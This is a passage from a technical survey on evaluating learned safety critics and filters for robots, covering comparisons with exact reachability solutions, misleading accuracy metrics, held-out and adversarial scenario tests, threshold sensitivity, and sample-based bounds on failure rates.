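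In the three-dimensional pursuit game, the controller from the critic with the largest error kept the evading car safe for 92.3% of starts, compared with at most 92.0% for the others. This is weak evidence that the controller was the best, because each evading car faced a pursuer derived from its own critic, and a poor critic may have produced a poor pursuer.

### Comparing training rules

Exact solutions are probably most useful for comparing ways to train a critic, since every method can be given the same data and checked against the same solution. Chen, Francis and colleagues used two problems. In the double integrator, a particle moves along a line, accelerates by at most 1 in either direction, and has to stay between −1 and 1. At speed $v$ it needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop, so a particle moving right is safe exactly when $x + v^2/2 \le 1$. At $x = 0.5$, for example, the highest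 safe speed is 1. In the other problem, a Dubins car had to reach a circle rather than avoid one.

They trained critics on the same random actions using the reachability rule, the discounted failure probability that Srinivasan and colleagues used, and a variant that deliberately overestimates risk. Because the best cut-off for the failure probability was uncertain, they scored each critic by AUROC, the chance that a random safe state gets a safer score than a random unsafe one. The critic trained with the reachability rule scored close to 1 on both problems and varied little over five training runs. The one trained with the failure probability did reasonably well on the double integrator but not on the car, and the variant that overestimates risk was consistently worse.

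This supports the reachability rule, but the comparison was not quite even, because that rule used distances while the other two used only whether a failure had occurred. The team also supplied the optimal controller during training, so the experiment did not test how hard it is to learn a fallback policy. AUROC measures only how well a critic ranks states, so a critic can score 1 and still have a badly placed threshold.

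Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, drop both the distances and the discount. Their critic $b$ labels each state and action 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe, and should satisfy

$$b(s,a) = i(s) + (1-i(s))\,\min_{a'} b(s',a')$$

where $i(s)$ is 1 if the state is itself a failure. The equation has several solutions. One of them labels everything unsafe, and it fits every recorded transition perfectly. They prove that every other solution marks out a region in which the system can stay safe for ever, but this region need not include all the safe states. A perfect training fit therefore can't show whether the critic is useful, whereas a comparison with the grid can.

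The test system was an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, angle and angular velocity, and fails when it falls past the horizontal. Training included some known safe examples near the upright position to keep the critic from learning the useless solution. The learned safe region lay inside the true one. A policy that chose at random among the actions the critic allowed kept the pendulum up in almost every episode. A discounted reachability critic matched this only at its strictest thresholds, where it allowed fewer actions.

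Another pendulum study shows why test runs alone are not enough. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), 20 runs started near the edge of each method's safe set, under the worst disturbance for that method. All three methods stayed safe in every run. Only the comparison with the largest possible safe set showed that the learned critic had recovered nearly all of it, while the two older methods had left out much more.

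### Accuracy figures that share a name

Studies from 2026 report agreement with the grid in several ways, and some of the metrics have misleading names. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats safe states as the positive class, so its false positive rate is the false-safe rate as defined here. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) instead uses "false-safe rate" to mean the share of states called safe that are really unsafe. By that definition, the true-state critic's 5.0% becomes 1.4%, which happens to match the image-based critic's rate under the definition used here.

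*DODGER* (2026), which presents a method for robots that move among obstacles, reports that its critic covered 94.7% of the Dubins car's unsafe set, a false-safe rate of 5.3%. A baseline covered 71.2%. False alarms were 8.9% for DODGER and 18.5% for the baseline, relative to the size of the unsafe set. By that measure, the image-based critic's false alarms would be 9.5% instead of 2.7%.

Jang and Xiao report recovery, the share of the true safe set that a critic calls safe. Recovery is one minus the false-unsafe rate, so it doesn't measure how often the critic calls unsafe states safe. One of their baselines recovered at least 98% of the safe set in each of nine obstacle settings, but its policy collided in up to 14.6% of runs.

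Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Both kinds of error lower it, so it doesn't show which occurred. Park and Tu report an IoU of 0.959 and a "precision" of 1.0000 for one critic in their pursuit game, but their formula for precision is actually the formula for recall, the share of safe starts that the critic recognises. If they used the formula as printed, the critic called safe about half of the starts from which its controller was caught. If they computed ordinary precision instead, the critic missed almost none of those starts, and its errors were false alarms.

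Despite this weakness, IoU can reveal complete failures. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) compared three training settings on seven systems with at most four state variables. The settings gave nearly identical results on the easy systems, but on a vertical drone and a cart with a balancing pole, the setting that relied on sampled examples produced a critic that classified no state as safe. The hard systems were unstable or had few controls, and their safe sets were thin because staying safe required an extreme action early. A critic that does well on the Dubins car may therefore fail on another problem that is just as small.

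### From three dimensions to a robot arm

If the critic matches the grid well, its training method can find the right answer when the data are plentiful and the input is informative. The method may still fail on larger systems, where several methods have already lost their accuracy. A bad match is much stronger evidence about harder problems, because a method that fails on the car is unlikely to succeed on them.

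The reachability rule that scored close to 1 for Chen, Francis and colleagues is one of them. Chen, Li and colleagues applied the same one-step discounted update to simulated humanoid robots, where it misclassified 49% to 60% of unsafe states as safe. They attribute this to failure information moving back only one step per update. Their own method, which looks many steps ahead, missed 0.2% of unsafe states on flat ground in simulation but 20% on the physical robot. The comparison with the car is rough because they scored the critics against the outcomes of a given policy and trained them for only 2,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for the car.

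DeepReach also did worse on larger problems. Its collision rate was at most 0.7% on Jang and Xiao's car problems but 13.2% for a ten-dimensional quadrotor in a large room. Grid methods cannot compute the true value for that quadrotor, so Jang and Xiao used a reference set of states from which at least one of about a thousand sampled control sequences avoided every obstacle. For systems of this size, researchers generally have to rely on sampled bounds instead of exact answers.

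A few large problems have exact solutions because they split into small ones. In a 40-dimensional example, one "publisher" variable influences 39 "subscribers" that do not influence each other. On this problem, Feng and colleagues found that a reinforcement learning baseline had a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 76%, while their own method had rates of 2.3% and 0.03%. The problem tests how well the methods scale, but its equations are known and smooth, and it involves no cameras, contact or soft objects.

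The arm with the bag of sweets lacks almost everything that made the car easy. For the car, an image and a heading give the whole state, and up to 200,000 recorded steps can cover its three dimensions fairly densely. For the arm, Nakamura and colleagues had 1,300 recordings and a latent of 98,304 numbers, and the cameras could not show where the sweets lay inside the bag. The car's fallback policy picks the best of three commands by trying them all. The arm has a continuous range of movements, so a second network has to learn to pick the best one, which adds another source of error.

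The car experiment therefore can't give an error rate for the arm. It does make a basic flaw in the method less likely, so if the arm spills sweets, the cause is more likely to be the world model, the training data or the learned fallback policy than the reachability equation. The simulated block task has no exact solution either, so nobody can say how many of its failures with the filter on began in a state where failure was still avoidable.

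## Testing on held-out and deliberately difficult scenarios

In a scenario test, researchers run the robot, or a simulation of it, in situations absent from the critic's training data and compare the critic's scores with what happens. They can do this even when nobody can compute the right label for every state, as with an arm that lifts a bag of sweets. How much the test reveals about generalisation depends mainly on how the new situations differ from the training data.

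### Degrees of separation

For the car that can only steer, the easiest test uses new episodes with the same obstacle and range of starting points but new random steering. A new layout moves the obstacle or adds another. A new task gives the car a different job, such as following a wall, which takes it into states the old job rarely produced. A new disturbance, such as a crosswind, changes what happens after each command. A new hazard family changes how things go wrong, such as when a car that has learned about obstacles comes to a ledge.

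Which of these changes is hardest depends on the critic. A new layout may be easy for a critic that receives the distance to the nearest wall but hard for one that uses camera images. A held-out test is therefore evidence only about the kinds of change it includes. If a team holds out a tenth of its episodes from one kitchen, a high score on them is evidence only of how well the critic works in that kitchen.

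### How scores become inflated

Splitting individual frames at random between the training and test sets can make a test misleading, because robots record many frames per second and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The toy car moves 5 cm between steps. If a team puts a random 20% of all frames into the test set, 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A critic that had only memorised its training labels would get nearly all of the test frames right. The team can avoid this by splitting the data by whole episode and keeping all episodes from the same scene or demonstration in the same set.

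An experiment on a physical arm suggests how large the effect might be. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a critic on 196 short windows from eight recordings. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hazards it detects and the share of safe cases it accepts) was 98.9% on those windows but 70.6% on windows from two other recordings. Splitting all the windows at random would probably have given a much higher figure than 70.6%.

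The Safe-Guard critic judges the next 16 commands to a robot arm, or about one second of movement. It takes as input the camera images, the arm's position, the commands and a picture of the likely outcome from the policy's own video model. It checks for unintended contacts, dropped objects and a few other dangers, such as a knife moving towards a hand. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, the arm retreats a short way and the policy tries again.

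Choosing the threshold on the test set also inflates a score, because the best threshold partly fits chance features of that sample. On a benchmark of 300 cases, Shan and colleagues found that this raised balanced accuracy by 0.5 points for their critic and by up to 2 points for three general-purpose AI models. The gain is small because they adjusted only one number, and it grows if a team also picks the best of many training runs. For example, if twenty critics would each detect 90% of hazards in the long run and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would detect about 95 of 100 test hazards. Teams should therefore choose the critic and threshold on separate data, as *WAtcher* did for its headline results.

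A team cannot safely reuse a threshold after retraining the critic. Three training runs of an earlier version of Safe-Guard differed only in their random seed, yet the best thresholds on the selection data were 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10.

Plain accuracy is especially misleading when failures are rare. In one closed-loop experiment, the policy proposed 9,936 movements, of which 178 were hazardous. Safe-Guard rejected 146 of the hazardous movements and 520 safe ones, for an accuracy of 94.4%. A critic that accepted everything would have scored 98.2%. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks Safe-Guard higher, at 88% compared with 50%.

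But balanced accuracy ignores how rare the hazards are, so it can hide a large number of false alarms. Safe-Guard's false-unsafe rate was about 5% both in this experiment and on the benchmark. On the benchmark, which has one hazard for every two safe cases, 94 of its 104 alarms were correct, compared with only 22% in the experiment. Estimating how often the robot will stop unnecessarily requires both the false-unsafe rate and a realistic estimate of how common hazards are.

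### Open-loop results for new scenes, tasks and hazards

Shan and colleagues created the data for Safe-Guard by deliberately spoiling good demonstrations. For example, they lowered the gripper's target into the table, opened the gripper early, or widened it slightly so that the object would slip. They then executed each altered movement and labelled it by its outcome. This gave 25,434 windows, 7,392 of them hazardous.

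On the 300-case benchmark, Safe-Guard detected 94 of 100 hazards (a 6% false-safe rate) and raised false alarms on 10 of 200 safe movements (a 5% false-unsafe rate). The benchmark shares no scenes with the training data. 101 of the safe cases have the same images and arm position as a hazardous case and differ only in the proposed movement, so a critic can't judge these cases correctly just by recognising scenes that look dangerous.

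In the knife cases, by contrast, the cut stays the same but the person's hand is in a different place. Shan and colleagues tested ten general-purpose AI models on these cases without special training. Eight flagged every dangerous cut, so they would have scored perfectly on a test with only dangerous cuts. But seven of those eight also flagged at least 86% of the safe cuts, apparently because they were reacting to the knife and ignoring the position of the hand.

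A larger test set, called "blind" because its scenes were new, has 1,352 windows from 319 scenes. Safe-Guard detected 567 of 613 hazards and raised 60 false alarms on 739 safe windows. Its balanced accuracy averaged 92.1% over three training runs. The same program generated the blind set and the training data, so the result provides little evidence about how well Safe-Guard detects new kinds of hazard.

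The appendix has harder tests, which used the earlier version of the critic. They include a comparison with a detector in the style of SAFE, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025. SAFE monitors a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and predicts from the model's internal features whether the task will fail. The error rates below follow from the reported balanced accuracies and detection rates:

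| Test data | Safe-Guard, false-safe | Safe-Guard, false-unsafe | SAFE-style, false-safe | SAFE-style, false-unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes, familiar tasks | 15.8% | 4.8% | 38.0% | 3.8% |
| Each task left out in turn | 30.5% | 7.5% | 49.7% | 9.3% |
| Four unseen tasks | 36.8% | 8.4% | 55.3% | 12.3% |
| The policy's own proposals | 26.0% | 3.4% | 43.7% | 8.3% |

Safe-Guard's false-safe rate roughly doubles on tasks missing from its training data. On four tasks that none of the detectors had trained on, such as lifting a pot and putting bottles in a dustbin, it missed more than a third of the hazards. The SAFE-style detector was weaker to begin with and also got worse. Shan and colleagues built their own version of SAFE and trained it on physical hazards instead of task failures, so its results are evidence about detecting hazards from a policy's internal features, but not a direct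 test of SAFE.

The row for new scenes also suggests that the benchmark is fairly easy. Both tests use new scenes, but the same version of Safe-Guard missed 15.8% of hazards here and only 5.7% on the benchmark. One likely reason is that the benchmark includes only events that are clear in the recording and excludes grazing contacts, which the training labels treat as hazards.

The critic performed worst on new hazard families. Shan and colleagues removed one family at a time from the training data and tested the critic on it. The critic missed an average of 38.7% of the hazards in the removed family, ranging from 22% for collisions with the table to 56% for gradual slips. The difference is probably because collisions look much alike, whereas a gradual slip starts with a tiny change in grip that the critic may never have learned to detect.

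Comparing the critic with general-purpose models also helps show how much of its success depends on familiarity with the tasks. The best of these models, GPT-6-Astra, trailed Safe-Guard by 15 points of balanced accuracy on the benchmark, even when given the imagined outcomes, the labelling rules and a few examples. On 200 windows from the unseen tasks, it trailed by only 2.6 points. It detected 43 of the 57 hazards in those windows, while Safe-Guard detected 36, but it wrongly flagged 27% of the safe windows, compared with 9% for Safe-Guard.

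### Letting the filter act

In a closed-loop test, the evaluator counts failures and completed tasks with and without the filter, ideally from the same starting positions. Shan and colleagues did this for 400 simulated runs on four familiar tasks in new scenes. Hazards occurred in 108 runs without the filter and 43 with it, a 60% reduction. On the four unseen tasks, the number fell from 119 to 69 out of 400, a 42% reduction. The robot also completed slightly more tasks with the filter than without it.

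A retreat may prevent an accident even if the critic's alarm was unfounded. The team therefore also tested a filter that rejected movements at random, as often as Safe-Guard did. In 80 runs in varied scenes, random rejection reduced the share of runs with a hazard only from 27.5% to 25%, while Safe-Guard reduced it to 10%. Most of the benefit thus came from choosing the right movements to reject.

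The meaning of a result on unseen tasks depends on which part of the system had not seen them. In *SafeLoop*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a filter to existing vision-language-action models without changing the models. A critic estimates how likely a hazard is and how soon it will occur, and a small network then decides whether to continue, save the arm's present position or return to a saved one. They tested the filter on 24 simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO collection, with 16 runs of each. With one base policy, the share of runs in which the arm collided, got stuck or moved uncontrollably fell from 22.9% to 5.7%.

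Some of those tasks came from LIBERO_90, a part of the collection that the base policy had not trained on. The critic's training data came from other parts of LIBERO, so these tasks were probably new to it too. But Lou and colleagues average their results over familiar and unseen tasks, so we can't tell from the 5.7% how well the critic generalises.

They also compared their filter with SAFE, using a different base policy. Without a filter, 20.8% of runs had a hazard involving the robot's body and 30.2% had one involving an object, such as a drop. SAFE with backtracking reduced these figures to 4.4% and 9.9%, and their filter reduced them to 5.2% and 6.8%. The difference for body hazards is about three runs out of 384. The larger difference for objects fits their observation that SAFE's scores often rose only after an object had fallen.

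In their master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) tested a new layout more directly by training a filter in a simulated maze and then adding a narrow wall. Without retraining, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 70% to 44%, compared with 65% to 41% in the original maze. The relative reduction was 37% in both.

The new wall was a limited test of generalisation, despite the apparently perfect result, because the simulator gives the critic the exact direction and distance of the nearest wall among its seven input numbers. The test shows that the critic had not just memorised where the old walls were, but it provides no evidence that a robot with a camera would find the new wall. Chen and Nan also tried a new disturbance that forced the agent towards danger for five steps. The filter then reduced the collision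 rate only from 78% to 66%, partly because it could not act during the forced steps.

Ju and colleagues varied the difficulty of their tests. They trained their four-legged robot on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground. In one series of tests, they added noise to a growing share of its actions, with a standard deviation of half the full action range. In another, they doubled the size of the pushes and made them increasingly frequent. Without a filter, the success rate collapsed under even occasional action noise but fell more gradually under pushes. Overall, the robot succeeded most often with their critic, outperforming a filter that looked only one step ahead.

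Such a sweep shows roughly where performance starts to decline, which a single test condition can't, and that rankings can depend on the disturbance. A variant of the critic that used a simulator model to predict the next state did better than the main version under frequent action noise, but worse under pushes. However, these success rates don't measure the critic alone, because the robot's policy had trained with the filter on and some of the improvement may come from a more careful policy.

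Ju and colleagues also compared critics that looked 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps ahead. The 25-step critic did best overall. The one-step critic tended to fail more often under strong disturbances, while the 50-step critic was over-cautious, which lowered the robot's reward and sometimes its success rate. They made this comparison under the same kinds of disturbance that they used for their main results, so they partly fitted the horizon to the test. They chose from only four options, so this probably inflated the results very little. More puzzlingly, their list of settings gives a horizon of five steps, which is not one of the four, so it is unclear which horizon produced the main results.

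The tests with unfamiliar bags of sweets were much smaller, but they tested new colours separately from stiffer bags. The filter handled the new colours but failed on two of the stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues also made one test difficult on purpose by pairing the filter with a policy they had trained to be unsafe. In the demonstrations, an expert lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. The policy therefore learned a movement that spills sweets from an open bag, often about 85% of them. With the filter on, there were fewer spills, and three of the four that remained lost less than 5% of the sweets. A count of spills alone would miss this reduction in the amount lost.

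### Sensitivity to the threshold

Each closed-loop result is for one threshold, and a slightly different threshold can give a very different result. The block task shows this most clearly. When Nakamura and colleagues tightened the discounted-risk critic's threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, runs with a fallen block dropped from 14 to 11 out of 50, while unfinished runs rose from 2 to 35. The rise in unfinished runs is too large to be chance, but the drop in fallen blocks could easily be. So we can be confident that the tighter threshold made the robot finish fewer runs, but not that it made the robot safer.

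Chen and Nan found something similar with Recovery RL, an earlier method that switches to a recovery policy when the critic's risk score exceeds a threshold. A simulated arm had to carry an object past a wall. Without a filter, it collided in 94% of 150 runs. With a threshold of 0.5, it collided in 6% but never completed the task. With a threshold of 0.8, it completed the task in 92% of runs but collided in 97%. They had tested several thresholds after training and picked 0.8 as the best, which should have favoured Recovery RL.

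Safe-Guard was less sensitive to its threshold. As Shan and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 and then 0.30, the share of runs with a hazard fell from 12.5% to 8.1% and then 5.6%. The time spent retreating rose from 1.0 to 1.8 and then 3.2 seconds per run. An engineer can work with this trade-off. A steep curve like the one for the block task is a warning sign even if the results at one threshold look good, because a small shift in the critic's scores in a new environment would have the same effect as moving the threshold.

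### How the filter changes the situations it must judge

Open-loop recordings usually come from a robot without the filter. Once the filter acts, the robot reaches different states, and the critic may be more or less accurate there.

The toy car shows why the states it visits under the filter may be harder for the critic than those in a driver's recording. A driver who heads straight for the obstacle crosses the edge of the unsafe set in one step. With a perfect filter, the car starts to turn at the edge and then follows it for about 14 steps, because its worst future margin stays at zero until it brushes past the obstacle. At the edge, even a tiny error can make a label wrong. A critic that is unreliable only within a few centimetres of the edge would make very few mistakes on the driver's recording, but it could make many while it controls the car.

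After Safe-Guard rejects a movement and the arm retreats, the policy often proposes a similar one, so the filter may also have to judge nearly the same action several times. The critic missed 18% of the experiment's 178 hazardous proposals, which came from only 105 runs. If its errors were independent, it would have a 33% chance of missing at least one of two hazardous proposals in a run. Its errors on similar movements are probably correlated, which would bring the chance closer to 18%.

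Some accidents begin before the critic can detect them. In the same experiment, 39 of the 400 runs still contained a hazard. The critic had missed a hazardous movement in 22 of them. In another 12, a movement looked safe within the critic's horizon of about a second but caused a hazard later, as when an object tips over after the arm has put it down. Two more hazards began during a retreat or an emergency stop, and three cases remained unclear. In a smaller test, even a perfect detector with the same short horizon left a hazard in 3.8% of runs.

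The fallback policy matters just as much. When Lou and colleagues left the arm in place and queried the policy for a new action, instead of moving the arm back to a saved position, the share of runs with a body hazard rose from 5.2% to 16.6%. A filter can also increase collisions. In the maze experiments, Recovery RL reduced the collision rate from 59% to 41% in a medium-sized maze, but in a larger one it raised the rate from 65% to 69% and the average number of collisions per run from 18 to 28.

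Interventions also make it harder for a critic to learn from experience. Chen and Nan compare this to a problem in medicine, where doctors give a treatment mainly to the patients at highest risk. If the treatment works, someone reading the records may conclude that those patients were never in much danger. Similarly, if a filter prevents collisions in dangerous states and the critic then trains on those runs, it may learn that the states are safe.

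In a simulator, researchers can check whether a rejected movement would have been hazardous by restoring the state and executing the movement. In one test, Shan and colleagues replayed all 208 movements that the filter had rejected and found that 47 caused a hazard. They also replayed 400 of the movements it had accepted, and two were hazardous. Researchers can't do this with a physical robot, but they could let a random sample of doubtful actions go ahead where the worst outcome would be minor, such as a few spilled sweets.

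### Searching for failures

Random tests rarely include the worst case. Suppose the toy car starts 1.2 m from the obstacle's centre, where a hard turn clears the obstacle by 14 cm. At every step, a gust of wind shifts the car towards or away from the obstacle by a random distance with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The car passes closest to the obstacle after about 16 steps. Because the gusts largely cancel each other out, their total shift by then has a standard deviation of only 4 cm. The car will therefore crash in roughly one run in 5,000, and a thousand random tests would most likely produce no crash.

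An adversary who controlled the wind could make the car crash every time by pushing it only 0.9 cm towards the obstacle at each of the 16 steps, and no single gust would look unusual. An adversarial search looks for such sequences automatically by changing the disturbances, rerunning the simulation and keeping the changes that bring the car closer to failure. Some versions train a second policy to choose the disturbances. The tests by Ju and colleagues use random pushes, which are less demanding because pushes in random directions partly cancel out, even when they are frequent.

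Without a limit on the disturbances, such a search finds failures that nobody needs to worry about. A single 14 cm gust would also make the car crash, but it would be 14 standard deviations from normal. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for collision-avoidance systems in aircraft, looks for the most likely failure instead. A typical version gives a sequence of disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the score

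$$\sum_t \log p(x_t) - \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ \alpha + \beta d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ describes how likely each disturbance is in normal use, $d$ is how close the run came to failure, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, with $\alpha$ large. The penalty steers the search towards failures, and the first term favours ordinary disturbances. Compared with still air, the 16 small gusts reduce the score by 6.3 and the single large gust reduces it by 101, so the search would prefer the small gusts. To test the critic in particular, one can start every run in a state that the critic calls safe and let the fallback policy steer.

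If a test run ends in a crash that recurs on replay, the starting state was not safe against every disturbance the test allowed, even if many other runs from it succeeded. But the crash doesn't always show that the critic was wrong. A critic that estimates the probability of failure would be right to give a low score to a state from which one run in 5,000 fails. The crash could also come from a flaw in the simulator, so it is worth checking whether it could happen to the real robot.

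We learn much less if the search finds no failures. It may have got stuck where no small change brought the car closer to the obstacle, or the dangerous disturbance may have been outside the set it searched. We can test the search by deliberately damaging the critic, for instance by loosening its threshold, and checking whether the search finds the resulting failures. If random trials produce no failures, we can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but that calculation doesn't apply directly to trials picked by a search.

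A search inside a world model can't find accidents that the model can't predict. Shan and colleagues mention a related weakness of Safe-Guard, which shares a video model with the policy it supervises. If that model can't predict a hazard, the policy may propose a movement that leads to it and the critic may accept the movement. A search in an independent simulator has a better chance of finding such cases.

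Deliberately difficult cases can also be unrepresentative. Safe-Guard missed 15.8% of the hazards that its makers had constructed, mostly by spoiling demonstrations, but 26% of those in the policy's own proposals. The second figure is based on only 96 hazards, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a critic can perform worse on the accidents its robot tends to cause than on those engineers think of.

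The team can use the failures found by a search to improve the critic. In counterexample-guided repair, the team adds each failure to the training data with the correct label, retrains the critic and searches again. The critic may learn only the particular cases that the search found. Those cases and near copies can no longer serve as test data, so the team needs new failures, preferably from a different kind of search. The team should also repeat the old tests, because retraining can introduce new errors.

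How much fixing one failure helps with others probably depends on the hazard. The results for hazard families missing from training suggest that examples of one kind of collision help with another, while gradual slips need examples of their own. Shan and colleagues also staged 60 hazardous runs on a physical arm, with a bottle in its path, a cup near the table edge or a gripper that came down too low. Without a filter, 43 of them ended in an accident. With a critic trained only in simulation, 25 did. Further training on the 196 windows from the real arm reduced accidents to 6, and false alarms in 60 harmless runs fell from 7 to 3. A critic trained on the real windows alone left 23 accidents. The windows showed different objects and layouts from the staged runs, so the critic had learned more than a few particular scenes. But the staged accidents were all of kinds it had trained on, and the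 windows were not failures found by a search.

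## Bounding the error rate from samples

A robot that completes every test run without a failure may still have a true failure rate well above zero. Suppose an arm lifts an open bag of sweets 20 times and never spills any. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of 20 clean runs is $(1-p)^{20}$, which is about 5% for $p$ = 14%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above 14% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out rates much lower than that. An arm that spills one time in ten would still complete 20 clean runs 12% of the time.

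After 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3%. In general, the limit after n runs without a failure is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 such runs to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Few teams can do that many with a physical robot, which is why the tightest bounds come from simulation.

The runs also have to be independent samples from the population whose error rate we want to bound. Feng and colleagues trained a critic for a simulated racing car on 20 tracks and tested it on three others. With the filter on, the car never crashed in 50 runs of 40 seconds on the new tracks, and without it, the car crashed in 48% of runs. Fifty runs without a crash limit the crash rate on those three tracks to about 6%. But if we want to know the share of all such tracks on which the car would crash, the sample size is three, which rules out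 only shares above 63%.

### Allowing for some failures

A large test of a learned critic nearly always turns up a few failures. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, show how to get a bound anyway. They draw $N$ random states from the region that the critic calls safe, simulate the fallback policy from each one, and count the $k$ runs that fail. They can then state that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the region is unsafe, provided that

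$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true share were $\varepsilon$. The right side, $\beta$, is the risk the team accepts that the sample is unrepresentative. With no failures, the condition becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$, which is the calculation for the sweets with $\beta$ = 5%. One failure in 100 runs raises the limit on $\varepsilon$ from 3.0% to 4.7%. The method comes from scenario optimisation, a branch of control theory that replaces a requirement on every possible case with the same requirement on a random sample.

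Simulated runs take little compute, so researchers can choose a tiny $\beta$. Certifying that at most 1% of a region is unsafe, with $\beta = 10^{-10}$, requires 2,292 samples, all of them safe, because $0.99^{2292}$ is just below $10^{-10}$. At 95% confidence ($\beta = 0.05$), 299 would be enough, so reducing the risk of a false certificate from one in 20 to one in ten billion takes nearly eight times as many samples.

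This matters because teams usually try many thresholds and keep the one that looks best. If a team runs 20 independent tests at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one undeserved certificate can be as high as 64%. With $\beta = 10^{-10}$, that chance is at most one in ten million even after a thousand tests.

Lin and Bansal's main example has three cars that must not collide. Like the toy car, each can only steer, and together they have nine state variables, too many for a grid. An earlier method, from *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, raises the critic's threshold to the highest value at which a run failed, draws a new sample above it, and repeats until no run fails. For the three cars, it could certify 0.56 of the state space as 99.999% safe. Lin and Bansal accepted some failures (731 in 3,684,118 runs) and certified 0.81 of the state space as 99.974%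 safe.

The permitted share of unsafe states rose from 1 in 100,000 to 26 in 100,000. Whether that increase is worth accepting depends on the robot, but a filter that treats nearly half of all states as unsafe would interfere a great deal.

The clean-sample method is also sensitive to a few bad errors. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* demonstrates the method on a poor critic for a single car, produced by stopping training far too early. With 75,683 samples per round, the method finished after four rounds with the threshold raised to 0.37. The critic's values are clearances in metres, so the certified region contained only states in which the critic predicted that the car would stay at least 37 cm from an obstacle of radius 25 cm.

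Repeated rounds complicate the guarantee, because each round is another chance for a bad region to produce a clean sample. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) use a similar loop to certify small regions while a simulated drone is racing. They treat the failed rounds as constructing the region and the final clean round, on fresh samples, as verifying it. They leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work, but a rough one is easy to derive. If the loop runs at most $M$ times, the chance that any region with too many unsafe states passes is at most $M\beta$, so ten rounds with $\beta$ = 0.001 give a risk of at most 1%.

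### Verified volume

Even a strong certificate is of little use if it covers only a tiny region, so researchers also report how much of the state space they can certify. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) called this "recovered volume" in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, and Feng and colleagues (2026) called it "verified volume". To compute it, researchers fix $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, raise the critic's threshold until the states above it pass the binomial condition, and report the share of all states above that threshold.

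The measure penalises both kinds of error. If a critic labels too few states safe, there is little to certify, and if it gives high scores to unsafe states, the condition fails until the threshold is so high that few or no states remain.

In the 2026 results, the volume a critic labels safe can differ greatly from the volume verified as safe. Feng and colleagues used $\varepsilon$ = 1% and $\beta = 10^{-10}$ for both the two cars at a bottleneck and a quadrotor that must fly through a gate. They compared their method with reinforcement learning and with the 2025 method, which guides the critic's training with the best of many simulated control sequences.

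| | Called safe | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, 2025 method | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Two cars, reinforcement learning | 99.97% | 0.0% |
| Two cars, 2026 method | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Quadrotor, 2025 method | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor, reinforcement learning | 67.7% | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor, 2026 method | 3.7% | 3.65% |

For the two cars, the policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. The binomial condition gives an upper limit of about 0.41% on its failure rate, well below 1%, even though the critic's false positive rate was 100%.

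Verified volumes are comparable only if they use the same set of states and the same error limit. The rows for the two cars cover ordinary traffic situations, in which the cars start at opposite ends and move slowly. Over the whole state space, the same critic had a verified volume of only 3.8%, mainly because in most random states a car faces the wrong way or is about to hit something at speed. The 2025 paper used a stricter error limit of 0.1%, and its method had a verified volume of 94% for a quadrotor avoiding a pillar, a problem in which most states are safe.

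A critic can have a verified volume of zero without being wrong everywhere. Feng, Qiu and Bansal trained one critic for a vertical drone on about ten million labelled examples. Its mean squared error against the exact solution was 0.41, compared with 7.81 for a critic trained only on the reachability equation, but both had a verified volume of zero. The critic trained with their own method had an error of 0.009 and a verified volume of 24.6%, close to the 26.2% of states that were truly safe. The critic's scores may also underestimate the fallback policy. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, Lin and Bansal could not certify any region until they retrained the value network on the outcomes of simulated runs, after which they certified 19% of the state space.

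All these certificates bound the share of unsafe states among those that the critic calls safe. The false-safe rate is instead the share of unsafe states that the critic calls safe. If only 0.5% of the sampled states are unsafe, a critic that calls every state safe can get a 1% certificate with a false-safe rate of 100%. Bounding the false-safe rate requires a sample of unsafe states.

### Calibrating an alarm on held-out hazards

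Conformal calibration bounds the rate of missed hazards by setting the alarm threshold from the critic's scores on hazards it has not trained on. Suppose a team has 199 such hazards, a critic that gives riskier actions higher scores, and a target of missing at most 5% of hazards.

The team scores all 199 hazards, multiplies the target by the number of hazards plus one (0.05 × 200 = 10), and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The filter rejects every action that scores at least that much. A new hazard's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 200 scores. The filter misses the new hazard only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

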